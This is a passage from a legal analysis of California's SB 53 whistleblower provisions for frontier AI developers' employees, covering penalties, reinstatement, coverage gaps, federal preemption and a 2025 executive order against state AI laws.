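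The Attorney General could respond to retaliation in two ways. If a developer's published framework promises not to punish employees who raise concerns, retaliation would also breach the framework, and the $1 million penalty could apply. The Attorney General could also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, as in the suit against OpenAI, because that law covers business practices that violate other laws. Both routes depend on the Attorney General choosing to act.

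### Whether these remedies deter a large company

The Institute for Law & AI argues that $10,000 will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. At $100 billion a year, which Meta and Google's parent Alphabet both exceed, a company takes in that much in about three seconds.

The Institute adds that whistleblower lawsuits could deter companies through damages and injunctions. Damages alone may not be much of a deterrent. Two years of the engineer's salary is $800,000, which would be a serious cost for a startup but not for Alphabet. Her claim would be larger if the company had also canceled her vested equity.

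An order that puts a fired whistleblower back on the safety team is probably a stronger deterrent than damages, because her return would show the rest of the team that the company had failed to get rid of her. Her lawsuit could also force the company to hand over internal messages about the model she reported, which executives might fear more than the damages. An arbitration clause would weaken this deterrent, because the public would be unlikely to see the evidence.

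The penalties for defying a court's reinstatement order are weak, at least under the Commissioner's procedure. An employer that willfully refuses to comply owes the worker $100 a day, up to $20,000. The engineer's salary comes to about $1,100 a day, so paying the penalty would be cheaper than taking her back. A judge could also hold the company in contempt, which most companies would want to avoid.

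Section 1107.1 is also weak, according to the Institute, because it does not protect whistleblowers' relatives. The Institute points out that both spouses often work in the AI industry in the Bay Area. If the engineer's husband worked for the same company and lost his job because of her letter, he could not sue under section 1107.1. Section 1102.5 does protect family members, but only if it covers the whistleblower's own report, and her letter alleged no breach of law.

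California could have copied the remedies in the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which, as Luskin notes, explicitly offers reinstatement with seniority, back pay with interest and special damages.

### Limits on the act itself

Section 1107.1 does not cover dismissals before 2026, so Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI has to rely on other laws.

SB 53 yields to a developer's federal contract only where the act "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. A contract that merely let the company choose its own staff would not conflict with a ban on retaliation, because the company could comply with both. A contract that required the company to remove anyone who disclosed details of a military project to state officials probably would conflict. If the engineer had worked on such a project, she would have been safer reporting to a federal authority, which section 1107.1 also allows. The exception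 applies only "to the extent" of the conflict, so the act would still protect her reports about the company's other models.

Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where federal law *preempts*, or overrides, it. The clause changes little, because the US Constitution already gives valid federal law priority, but it makes clear that the rest of the act stays in force if federal law displaces one part. The act also preempts local rules adopted since 1 January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco probably could not pass an ordinance to protect the contractors the Legislature left out.

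President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he wanted to prevent "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn state rules and threatened to withhold funds for high-speed internet from states that did not comply.

The order cannot repeal SB 53. To overturn the act, the federal government would have to persuade a court that the act conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and filing a lawsuit would not by itself suspend it. The order did not stop Newsom from seeking wider incident reporting in September 2026. The threat to withhold funds, however, puts pressure on legislators without a court ruling.

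Congress could pass a statute that preempts state rules on AI models but leaves state employment law alone. Lawyers would then argue over which kind of law section 1107.1 is. The developer would say that the section regulates AI, because it applies only to companies that train very large models. The employee would say that it regulates how an employer treats its staff. The employee's argument is good, but the section's definition of catastrophic risk gives the developer some support.

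The act's provisions are severable, so a ruling against only the transparency chapter would leave part of the whistleblower law in force. Covered employees would still be protected for reporting catastrophic risks, but they could no longer count on protection for reporting breaches of the struck-down rules. If federal law displaced section 1107.1 itself, section 1102.5 would still protect employees who reported other violations of law. The engineer would have almost no protection left, because the danger she reported broke no law and her wrongful dismissal claim also depends on section 1107.1.
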